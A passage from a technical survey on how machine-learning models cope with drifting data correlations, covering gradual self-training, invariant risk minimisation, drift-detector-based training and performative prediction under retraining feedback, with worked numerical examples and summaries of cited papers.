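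Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) proved a bound without exponential growth in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They measure drift by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of inputs and labels into the other. Write Δ_W for its average between consecutive rounds. They assume that inputs have length at most 1, that neither a model's output nor the loss can change abruptly, and that the model class has limited capacity. For networks with L layers, the final error is at most

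ε₀ + O( TΔ_W + T/√n + T·√(log(1/δ)/n) + 1/√(nT) + √((log nT)^(3L−2)/(nT)) + √(log(1/δ)/(nT)) ),

where ε₀ is the first model's error on its own round. The error now grows in proportion to T. For a fixed start and end, the bound also suggests that some intermediate number of rounds is best, and in their experiments the error did first fall and then rise as they added rounds. In an extended version, *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) generate artificial rounds to fill the gaps when the real ones are too far apart.

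However, the newer bound doesn't show that self-training helps. Its proof uses the fact that any model's error on two distributions differs by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between them. Applying this to the first and last rounds gives a bound of ε₀ + O(TΔ_W) for the original model without retraining, which is at least as good as the bound for self-training. The older bound does show a benefit when the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited. In that case, gradual self-training keeps the error at zero however far the data drift in total, while the original model may end up misclassifying every example.

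### Pseudo-labels as a shortcut fades

Rotating digits and fading shortcuts are both gradual shifts, but rotation changes every image slightly, so the old model still labels most of them correctly. As a shortcut fades, most examples look the same as before, while a growing minority change a lot because they have the opposite value of S.

Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change with the digits. They mixed in more images already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, in steps of 5%, instead of increasing the rotation. The total variation distance between rounds was small, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy on the final round, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on that round.

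The theorem also gives no useful bound for the two-feature example. If S's agreement with the label falls by even 1%, some examples must move from S = +1 to S = −1, a distance of 2. The theorem then requires R to be below ½, and models with such small weights start with so much loss that the bound is never below 1.

A model trained on the true labels of round 1 follows S, so every pseudo-label it produces is the value of S.

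| Round | S agrees with true label | S agrees with pseudo-label | C agrees with pseudo-label | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 26% | 90% |

S predicts the pseudo-labels perfectly, so retraining removes whatever influence C had. Nothing in the data reveals the problem, and accuracy on pseudo-labels would be 100% in every round. Using the model's probabilities instead of hard labels doesn't help, because the old model already fits its own probabilities perfectly. A model that initially followed C would keep its 20% error throughout. Self-training therefore preserves whichever feature the model relied on when the labels ran out.

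### Does the order of the rounds help?

Gradual self-training depends on taking the rounds in order. Order might also help when the rounds are labelled, since the latest rounds usually resemble the present most. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) tested this with the *Seq-to-Final* benchmark. They built five sequences of four rounds from small colour photographs, with 20,000 labelled images in all, 4,000 of them in the final round. They scored only accuracy on the final round. They also used the school portraits, divided by decade.

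The comparison covered 16 methods. Some trained on all rounds together, others trained on the old rounds together and then adapted to the last, and the rest used the order of the rounds, for instance by fine-tuning on one after another. The table shows four simple approaches, including training on the final round alone, with accuracies averaged over 12 network designs.

| Change between rounds | Final round only | All rounds pooled | Old rounds pooled, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned in order |
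|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then swapped labels, then rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| Rotation, then noise, then swapped labels | 54% | 19% | 61% | 61% |
| Rotation in a direction that depends on the label | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Increasing red tint | 55% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| New subtypes within each class | 40% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
| School portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 94% |

The first two columns illustrate the window trade-off. When the change was a red tint, which alters little that matters, pooling all the data added ten points. When the labels were swapped in the last round, most of the pooled data contradicted it, and pooling subtracted 35 points. Fine-tuning on the final round did better than either, because the network could keep the visual features it had learned from old data and change how it used them. The window bounds don't cover this option, since they assume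 the learner gives every example in the window the same weight.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the methods that used the order offered no improvement. On the portraits, one such method reached 94%, against 89% for a method that ignored the order, but another that ignored it, retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the rest, reached 93%. This last method was also the best when the labels changed last, at 64%. Methods that used the order by training linked models for all the decades at once reached only 65% to 68% on the portraits, well below training on the final period alone.

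The sequences are short and most of the changes are abrupt, so ordered methods have few small steps to follow. The benchmark also has labels in every round, so a developer can use those from the final round to correct the model directly. Self-training, by contrast, has to adapt the model through intermediate rounds on which the labels it generates are still mostly right.

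## Whether to follow changing correlations or keep only the constant ones

The bounds in the previous section apply to error on the newest distribution. A developer who cares only about that error should use any feature that currently predicts the label, including shortcuts, and drop it when it stops working. But if the model needs to stay accurate after an abrupt change, the developer should use only features that have predicted the label in the same way in every round. These aims conflict whenever a shortcut currently predicts better than the core features.

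### The cost of being one round late

In the four-round example, the shortcut S agrees with the label 95%, 85%, 50% and 10% of the time in successive rounds, while the core feature C agrees with it 80% of the time in every round. A model fitted to each round would adjust to these changes immediately, but a deployed model has learned from earlier data.

| Round | Accuracy if matched to the round | Accuracy if trained on the previous round | Accuracy using only C |
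|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of rounds 2 to 4 | 85% | 71.7% | 80% |

The late model gains five points over C in round 2 and loses 30 in round 3. By round 4 it has learned to ignore S, although reversing S would have improved its results in that round.

Slower drift changes the result. If S agrees with the label 95%, 93%, 91% and 89% of the time, the late model follows S throughout and averages 91% in rounds 2 to 4, 11 points better than C.

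More generally, suppose S's agreement falls by at most d points per round and the model always learns from data that are k rounds old. Once S drops below 80%, the model still follows it for k rounds, in which it does worse than C by at most d, 2d, …, kd points. The total loss from the switch is therefore at most

d · k(k + 1)/2.

At two points per round, this is 2 points for a delay of one round and 20 points for a delay of four. Before the switch, the model may have gained up to 15 points in every round. Following the shortcut therefore helps when the correlation changes little during the delay. Waiting for labels lengthens the delay, and so does a long training window, because its examples are older on average.

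### Does continual training remove shortcuts by itself?

Following correlations would be less risky if a model that kept training eventually stopped using shortcuts. Researchers on the Alignment Forum have debated whether this happens in cases of causal confusion, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies an outcome as its cause. In their example, a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream in sunny weather, but the model cannot see the weather. When wearing shorts, this person buys ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't. If 80% of the days with shorts are sunny, the person buys ice cream on 77% of them. In a place where only 20% of those days are sunny, the figure is 38%. Pooling data from both places gives a number in between, which is wrong for both.

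People worried about causal confusion argued that fine-tuning on each new distribution would only teach the model the new correlation, so it would predict well until the next shift and then fail again. Others objected that repeated failures might gradually correct the confusion. They added that patterns holding only in some places are an inefficient way to summarise varied data, so larger models might learn the true causes instead. A network might also infer a hidden cause, such as the weather, from other inputs, such as sunscreen. The reply was that without experiments or labels for the different places, training cannot establish which of the network's inferences about hidden causes are right. The debate did not settle whether training on data gathered while the model acts in the world would be enough.

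Whether to follow changing correlations depends mainly on how much of the label the core features leave unexplained. In the watermark example, they leave nothing unexplained, and continued training does gradually reduce the model's reliance on new shortcuts. In the four-round example, C is wrong 20% of the time, so a shortcut that currently works always lowers the loss, and the model will keep using it however much it is retrained on the newest data. Even perfect core features don't guarantee that a neural network will keep relying on them, since the networks in Lesort's experiments with coloured squares found a good solution and then lost it.

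### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an objective that excludes shortcuts deliberately. They split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier is the best possible one in every round:

w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for every round e,

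where R_e is the expected loss in round e and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. For the squared and logistic losses, this is equivalent to requiring the average label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in all rounds, at every feature value that they share. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses the pair of Φ and w with the lowest total loss among those that meet this condition.

In the two-feature example, a representation that keeps only C qualifies, because its best weight is 1.39 in every round. Representations that keep S, alone or with C, don't qualify, because their best weights change from round to round. A representation that discards both features also qualifies, but its loss is higher than C's, so IRM chooses C.

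Rounds 1 and 2 are enough for IRM to reach this answer, although the best predictor for the pooled data follows S. Minimising the error in the worst round wouldn't help, since S is wrong at most 15% of the time in these two rounds, while C is wrong 20% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a solution to such a worst-round problem is also a point where some weighted average of the rounds' losses has zero gradient. Minimising worst-round error can therefore favour a shortcut, just as pooling does.

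The exact problem is hard to solve, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each round. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Zheng and colleagues adapted this penalty for malware detection. For a model that uses only S and is fitted to rounds 1 and 2 together, the derivative is −0.11 in round 1 and +0.11 in round 2, so a larger weight would lower the loss in round 1 and a smaller weight would lower it in round 2. For a model that uses only C, the derivative is zero in both rounds. But the model with S has the lower loss, so the model with C has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 14.5, or about 74 for the slow decline from 95% to 89%. With a smaller λ, the developer gets a model that still depends on the shortcut.

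IRM protects against future shifts only if the past rounds differ enough to expose the shortcuts, the constant features are in the data and predict well, and the future is close enough to the past for the learned rule to still work.

### Do the rounds differ enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data in which every feature equals a mean times the label, plus normally distributed noise. The means change from round to round for shortcut features but not for core features. With a linear model and unlimited data, IRM finds the core features if the rounds outnumber the dimensions of the shortcut features. Otherwise, IRM relies on shortcuts, and some predictor that uses only shortcuts has a lower loss than the best one that uses only core features.

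This happens because changes in different shortcuts can cancel out. Suppose two shortcuts have means of 3 and 1 in round 1 and 1 and 3 in round 2, with noise of variance 1. Their sum has a mean of 4 and the same noise in both rounds, so the same classifier is best in both, and IRM treats the sum like a core feature. A third round in which both means were 1 would reveal the difference, because the sum's mean would fall to 2. Each round adds one equation that the shortcuts' weights must satisfy, so some combination can usually stay constant until there are more rounds than shortcuts. With 100 shortcuts and monthly retraining, that would take more than eight years.

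*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* similarly requires many rounds for its guarantee: on the order of n for linear models with n inputs, and nᵖ for polynomials of degree p. With ten inputs and degree 3, that is about a thousand rounds. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, still list insufficiently diverse training rounds among the reasons that an improved version of IRM fails to generalise. Their method, which adjusts the strength of the penalty during training, beat its predecessor in most of their tests.

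### Are the constant features present and sufficient?

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* also gives conditions under which the predictor built on constant features has the best worst-case loss. For given values of these features, the label must have the same mean and variance in every possible round, and the other features must add no information in at least one possible round. In round 3 of the two-feature example, S adds no information and no model can be more than 80% accurate, so C's guarantee of 80% over all rounds is the best possible. If S could never fall below 89%, no such round would exist, and it would be better to follow S, which would guarantee 89%.

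The paper compares how much data the two methods need. It considers IRM with a penalty of at most about ε, a finite set H of candidate models and a squared loss. When the shortcut is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, the linear guarantee requires

(16·L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L bounds the derivative in the penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned weights are then within √ε of the weights that use only constant features. Halving this distance takes 16 times as much data. Empirical risk minimisation never reaches those weights, even with unlimited data. Under covariate shift, however, both methods converge to the same model and need about the same number of examples, so IRM has no advantage.

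Experiments with versions of the coloured digits followed this pattern. When the colour was an effect of the label, IRM had a much lower error than ordinary training once the colours reversed. Under covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. When colour and label had a common cause, IRM had an error of 45% and ordinary training 70%. IRM barely beat random guessing in that case, and a model that used only the digits would have had an error of 25%.

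The assumption fails if a cause of the label is missing from the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example with 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the model predicts demand from four weather measurements and each day is a round. An older method searched for sets of inputs with a constant relation to the label and found none, so it predicted the average every time. Its squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four measurements. Zuo and Wang also cite several comparisons in which methods restricted to causal or constant features did no better than ordinary training. One explanation they cite is that the shifts in many benchmarks leave the shortcuts intact.

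### Does the future resemble the past?

For linear models with enough rounds, IRM's guarantee holds however far the shortcuts drift. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear models. They constructed a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM objective and, on the training rounds, makes nearly the same predictions as the best invariant predictor. On rounds whose shortcut means are far enough from those in training, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the shortcuts' correlations with the labels reverse, its accuracy is close to zero.

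A flexible network can do this by using core features for inputs that resemble its training data and shortcuts for all others. The penalty is computed only from losses on the training rounds, so it does not penalize those shortcuts. The theorem shows that such a solution exists, not that gradient descent finds it, so IRM may still help in practice. But IRM is no longer guaranteed to work in the case it was designed for. If future rounds stay within the range of past ones, a shortcut that has worked throughout that range is often worth keeping.

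### When rounds arrive one at a time

IRM compares rounds, so it needs data from several of them at once. With only round 1 of the two-feature example, the model that gives S a weight of 2.94 has a penalty of zero, because that weight is the best one for the round. The same is true of a weight of 1.73 in round 2. IRM therefore allows the same shortcuts as ordinary fine-tuning when it is applied to each round separately. Storing old examples with their round labels would solve this, although a developer can't easily tell in advance how many are enough.

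Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, carry information forward in the model instead. They replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, q. In round t, they look for the distribution that minimises

(expected loss in round t) + β · KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁),

subject to a condition like IRM's, that small changes to the distribution over classifiers would not improve it. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to weights that p rules out. Weights that one round has excluded therefore stay excluded, and over many rounds only those acceptable in every round should remain.

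In practice, the method uses normal distributions, which never rule out any weights completely, so the KL term mainly keeps the new weights near the old ones. If the model learned a shortcut in round 1, the KL term protects that shortcut, as elastic weight consolidation does.

Alesiani and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits, with 30,000 images per round. Models had to tell even digits from odd ones, with 25% of the labels flipped, so a model using only the digit could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images and in 10% of the test images. After training on two rounds in sequence, existing methods, including ordinary IRM, scored below 25%. The best of the new variants scored 46%, still worse than guessing. It reached 47% after six rounds and fell to 31% after ten. Ordinary IRM scored 67% when trained on both rounds at once.

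They had more success with a method that splits a single dataset into artificial rounds. With 50,000 images from one round, the split raised IRM's accuracy from about 10% to 67%. With 10,000 images it reached only 43%, and with 1,000 only 13%. For a developer with one large dataset, these results favour looking for contradictions within it over passing a distribution from round to round.

### Features that look free of drift

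*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) also works without round labels, but it needs the examples in the order they arrived. The method trains a network to predict the label from features whose values show no sign of drift over time. "Deceptive" refers to fooling an automatic drift detector, not to models that deceive people.

For concept shift, the detector checks whether the features of each class look the same over time:

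1. For each example so far, compute the distance between its features and the most similar features among the other examples with the same label.
2. Rank the newest example's distance among those of its class, as a number between 0 and 1. Without drift, these ranks are independent and spread evenly over that range.
3. Let an imaginary gambler bet against an even spread. Without drift, the chance that the gambler's capital ever exceeds 1/α times the starting amount is at most α.

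Raising an alarm when the gambler's capital reaches 100 times its starting value would therefore give a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Majumdar replaces the ranks with smooth approximations and adds the average capital to the training loss, so that gradient descent favours features on which the gambler can't make money.

In the two-feature example, C has the same distribution within each class in every round, but S doesn't, so the detector would reject S. The detector has to compare within classes because S is +1 in half of all inputs in every round. A detector that ignored the labels and tested S by itself would find no drift.

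Majumdar's test on coloured digits used 2,000 training images. The colour disagreed with the label in 10% of the first half, 40% of the second half and 90% of the test images. Accuracy under ordinary training collapsed on the test images, where the correlation between colour and label was reversed. The new method performed about as well as IRM, which was given the boundary between the two halves. In a simpler task with two numerical inputs, the shortcut weakened continuously, so IRM had no separate rounds to compare. The new method's accuracy on this task came close to 75%, the highest possible without the shortcut.

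However, the results seem fragile. When Majumdar varied the settings in the simpler task, the average test accuracy over five training runs ranged from 51% to 72%. The main experiment's settings gave only 63% in these runs.

The method can also hide the drift in the training data without preparing the model for future drift. In Majumdar's simulated robot task, the colours of a table and a bowl varied only in their blue and green components. A network could learn to ignore those two components and still fail when the red one changed. A weak detector may also miss drift. Finally, the method can reject a core feature. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is X₁ plus noise, and the spread of X₁ differs between rounds. IRM can keep X₁ because the rule for predicting the label from it never changes, but this method can reject X₁ because its changing spread looks like drift.

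### Using a shortcut while it can be trusted

Zuo and Wang argue that a developer shouldn't always have to choose between keeping a shortcut and dropping it. Suppose the label is Y = U + V + noise, where V is an observed cause and U is a hidden one. The developer also observes Z = U − V + noise, which does not affect Y but carries information about U. U, V and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. A model that uses only V has a mean squared error of 2. The best model with both inputs predicts 1.5·V + 0.5·Z and has an error of 1.5. If Z becomes noisier and the weights stay the same, this model still has a lower error than the one that uses only V until the added noise reaches a variance of 2, and a higher error beyond that.

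The extra noise in Z is visible without labels, because it raises the variance of Z. Zuo and Wang's method uses such signs as follows:

1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the inputs, on all rounds pooled.
2. For each past round, record a summary of its inputs, such as their variances and correlations, and the error of every predictor.
3. Train a selector to choose a predictor from the summary.
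4. In a new round, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

The selector can learn when to drop Z only if Z became unreliable in some past round. The error bound shows how many rounds the method may need. For losses between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, one term of the bound is 0.55 with 20 rounds and 0.08 with 1,000. The bound assumes that rounds are drawn independently from a fixed collection of possible rounds, and steady drift violates this assumption.

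On the bicycle data, the method lowered the squared error from 35.1 for ordinary regression to 33.8. A more flexible model, which used each day's summary to adjust the weight of every input, lowered it to 30.4. For most of the test days, the training data included both earlier and later days, so the experiment wasn't a test of predicting the future.

The flexible model can fail badly on unfamiliar rounds. In a study of incomes that treated each US state as a round, the methods differed little when the models learned their own summaries. With a fixed summary, however, the flexible model's squared error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.9 for Zuo and Wang's method and 0.8 for ordinary regression. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, and the flexible model extrapolated its weights, which choosing among fixed predictors avoids.

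Neither approach works when two different shifts have the same effect on the inputs. In the example with U, V and Z, noise added to the hidden cause U raises the variance of Z exactly as much as noise added to Z itself.

| Noise of variance 4 added to | Variance of Z | Error using V only | Error using V and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Z | 7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| U | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |

The distribution of V and Z is the same in the last two rows, but the developer should drop Z in one case and keep it in the other. No rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can make the right choice in both.

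The two-feature example has the same ambiguity. If S agrees with the label with probability p, then C and S match on a fraction 0.2 + 0.6·p of the inputs. A developer who is sure that C is still 80% reliable can calculate p from the match rate without labels. A match rate of 26% implies that p is 10%, so the model should reverse S. But if C's agreement with the label had fallen to 23% while S's stayed at 95%, the inputs would look the same, and a model that reversed S would be wrong 95% of the time. A few new labels would show which case is true. Among ten labelled examples, S would typically agree with one label in the first case and with nine or ten in the second.

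## When deploying the model changes the correlations

In nearly all the examples so far, each round's data would have been the same whichever model the developer had deployed. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change the correlations the next model learns. Researchers call a deployed model's influence on its future data "performativity".

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples with opposite effects. A model that predicts death can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, who then die. Predictions of readmission can be self-defeating if the hospital offers follow-up care to high-risk patients and they stay well as a result.

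Two examples with invented numbers show how deploying a model can change a correlation. Suppose half the patients have a certain diagnosis, and 60% of them die, compared with 20% of the others. The correlation between diagnosis and death is 0.41. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with the diagnosis and their death rate rises to 90%, the correlation rises to 0.70, and the next model will rely on the diagnosis more. For readmission, suppose half the patients live alone, and 40% of them return to hospital, compared with 10% of the others. The correlation between living alone and readmission is 0.35. If follow-up care lowers the rate for patients who live alone to 10%, the correlation disappears. A model trained on the new data no longer flags these patients, so the hospital stops giving them follow-up care and the correlation returns.

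Both changes are concept shifts, because patients with the same features now have a different chance of the outcome. A deployed model can also cause covariate shift, for instance when a triage system changes which patients arrive.

Better records sometimes solve the problem. In bank lending, a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, which leads to more defaults. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model could predict default for a given interest rate. That requires data in which similar people received different rates. For the same reason, if every patient who lives alone gets follow-up care, the records can't show what would happen to these patients without it.

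### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard framework in *Performative Prediction*. Its central object is the distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Repeated risk minimisation fits each model to the data that its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the weights that minimise the expected loss on D(θₜ).

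A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data produced by its deployment returns the same model. It is the best model for that data. The map from deployed models to data distributions never changes, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times.

One of their examples has a single feature X, which is +1 or −1 (here with equal probability). The model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The number μ is the association that would exist anyway, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Under the squared loss, retraining gives

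θₜ₊₁ = μ + ε·θₜ.

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. Meanwhile, the correlation between X and the event rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

When each model is tested on the data its own deployment produces, the model with the lowest loss is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, not the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. When X = +1, it predicts a probability of 75% although the true probability is 67.5%, whereas the stable model's predictions match the true probabilities. The optimal model still has the lower squared error (0.225 against 0.230) because deploying it makes the event easier to predict. In a hospital, a reduction in error like this could come from more deaths among the patients the model predicted would die.

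Their convergence theorem has three conditions:

- The map is ε-sensitive, meaning that the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most β times the change in the example or in the weights.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (γ/2)·‖θ‖².

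Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ < 1, that is, ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. With ρ = 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance to that model.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions doesn't hold. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even very weak feedback can make the model alternate between two extremes forever. A neural network's loss usually isn't convex, so the theorem mainly covers simpler models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on the weights.

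Retraining can also fail to converge when the response to a model is sudden. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, all completely wrong. A constant prediction of ½ would halve the error. The readmission example has a similar cycle, because follow-up care starts or stops when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise gives a discontinuous map with no stable point.

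Convergence does not guarantee a good model, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, once ρ exceeds ½, the only stable model is the one with the highest loss on the data it produces. For ρ between ½ and 1, a developer who retrained until the model stopped changing would end up with that model. This matters less when the feedback is weak, because every stable model lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one.

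Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky without changing their actual risk of default. All applicants face the same costs and benefits, so they all shift a given feature by the same amount. This is a concept shift, since a given number of credit lines now indicates a different risk. But adding a constant to a feature does not alter its correlation with default, so the feature still ranks applicants as well as before. A model with no penalty on its weights could adapt by changing only its constant term. This kind of gaming would weaken the correlation only if some applicants could shift the feature more than others.

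### Strong feedback and stable signals

The convergence theorem requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when it is large. In one of the paper's examples, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. After the platform deploys a model f, the average outcome for an input X is

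α·f*(X) + β·f(X).

Here f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that no model influences, such as a video's quality. Its strength is α, and β is the strength of the feedback (unrelated to the smoothness constant above). Retraining minimises the average of

(f(X) − Y)² + δ·f(X)²,

where δ sets a penalty on large predictions.

We can solve this for each input separately. Write m for the average outcome at that input and a for the prediction. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is (a − m)² + δ·a². Its derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δ·a, is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the average outcome for m gives the recursion

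fₜ₊₁ = (α·f* + β·fₜ)/(1 + δ).

Covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs, has no effect as long as every input keeps occurring. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each input independently.

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 2, so the model's influence is 20 times as strong as the stable signal. Let the first model consist entirely of an unrelated signal of size 1. With δ = 4, each round multiplies the unrelated signal by 2/5 = 0.4, and the weight of the stable signal approaches 0.1/(5 − 2) = 0.033.

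| Retrainings | Unrelated signal, δ = 4 | Stable signal, δ = 4 | Unrelated signal, δ = 0 | Stable signal, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.028 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 16 | 1.5 |

With the penalty, the stable signal outweighs the unrelated one after four rounds. Without it, the unrelated signal doubles every round and stays at least ten times as large as the stable one.

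The recursion converges if β is strictly between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. It converges without a penalty when β is between −1 and 1. Negative values of β describe self-defeating predictions. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the stable signal outweighs an unrelated one of size 1 after seven rounds.

Retraining recovers the ranking of the videos but not the correct level of the predictions. In the example with β = 2 and δ = 4, the final predictions are 0.033·f*, while the actual outcomes average 0.167·f*, five times as much. The performatively stable model for the ordinary squared loss, α/(1 − β)·f* = −0.1·f*, is even worse because it ranks the videos in exactly the wrong order. (Here f* is measured from the average video, so negative values mean below average.) The model is stable because the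 outcomes it produces average 0.1·f* − 0.2·f* = −0.1·f*, which matches its predictions.

The ranking is guaranteed to stay correct only if feedback is equally strong for every input. When feedback strength varies, the prediction for input x converges to α·f*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). Suppose the stable part of the watch time, α·f*(x), is 0.10 for one video and 0.08 for another, and their feedback strengths, β(x), are 1 and 3. With δ = 4, the final predictions are 0.025 and 0.040, so the less appealing video ranks first because promotion raises its watch time more.

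The penalty also works only if smaller predictions have less influence. A platform that always shows its top-ranked videos first would show the same ones if every prediction shrank by the same factor. For such cases, Hardt analyses normalisation, which rescales the model to length 1 before each deployment:

zₜ₊₁ = (α·f* + β·zₜ) / ‖α·f* + β·zₜ‖.

Let φ be the angle between the deployed model and the stable signal f*. Hardt proved that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β) for any β ≥ 0, unless the first model points exactly opposite to f*. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the factor is 0.95, and it takes 18 rounds for the stable signal to outweigh an unrelated one, compared with four under the penalty. The penalty is faster because it shrinks the model's predictions and so reduces their influence, whereas a normalised model's influence stays the same.

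A stable signal is independent of the model, but it isn't necessarily a core feature. Cows stand on grass whatever a classifier predicts, so the background in the earlier photographs would count as part of the stable signal for as long as the correlation lasted. If loud thumbnails attract viewers regardless of the platform's predictions, retraining will keep that shortcut too. Hardt also allows the stable signal to drift. If the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the first model's influence still fades, but later models follow the drifting signal. Retraining can therefore remove correlations that the model created, but it doesn't protect against temporary correlations that arise independently of the model.

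The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on generated text. Suppose each round's data are 10% real text and 90% text from the latest model. Each retraining then multiplies the model's deviation from the distribution of real text by 0.9, and 22 rounds reduce it by 90%. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds real and generated text in the same proportions, the deviation after t rounds is proportional to t^(−0.1), so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. Replay slows the correction here because most of the stored text contains the errors of earlier models. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can build up when models learn from their own output.

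### Feedback and outside drift together

Hardt's basic recursion has a fixed stable signal, but real systems usually face drift from the world as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − a)·D(θ) + a·Pₜ.

The deployed model influences only the first part. Pₜ is the outside part, which may drift for any reason, and a is its share of the data. (Their model also lets the share vary between rounds.)

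Retraining multiplies the model's distance from round t's stable point by at most (1 − a)·ρ, where a is the share of the data that the model can't influence. Such data therefore dampen the feedback. If ρ = 1.25 and all the data respond to the model, retraining might never settle. If 40% of the data don't respond, the factor is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, and retraining closes at least a quarter of the remaining distance each round. With this ρ, the factor is below 1 whenever more than 20% of the data don't respond.

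The stable model now moves as Pₜ drifts, so Lee and Zrnic bound the regret, the total extra loss of the deployed models compared with each round's stable model. With r = (1 − a)·ρ,

regret ≤ L/(1 − r) · (initial distance to the stable model + path length).

L limits how fast the expected loss can change with the weights. The path length is the total distance the stable model moves over all rounds. If Pₜ settles, the path length can stay finite and the average regret per round goes to zero. If the stable model keeps moving at a steady rate, the path length keeps growing and the bound still allows a constant loss per round, much as the window bounds do for drift at a constant rate.

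They also bound the path length. With a constant share a, the stable model moves in each round by at most

(β/γ) · a/(1 − r) · (Wasserstein distance between Pₜ and Pₜ₊₁),

where β and γ are the constants from the convergence theorem. Suppose β/γ = 1, ρ = 1.25 and a = 0.4. The stable model can then move 1.6 times as far as the outside distribution, and since 1/(1 − r) is 4, each unit of outside drift adds up to 6.4·L to the regret. If the model had no influence at all, the figure would be L. With a = 0.25 it would be 64·L. These are upper limits, but they suggest that feedback can greatly amplify drift from the world when r is close to 1.

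Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people, in which some applicants adjusted their features to suit the model. When the outside distribution changed at random in every round, regret was lowest if its share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, the order reversed, and regret was lowest if all the data came from outside. Regret is measured against the stable model, which can itself be poor, so predictions may still be inaccurate when regret is low.

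### Labels only for accepted cases

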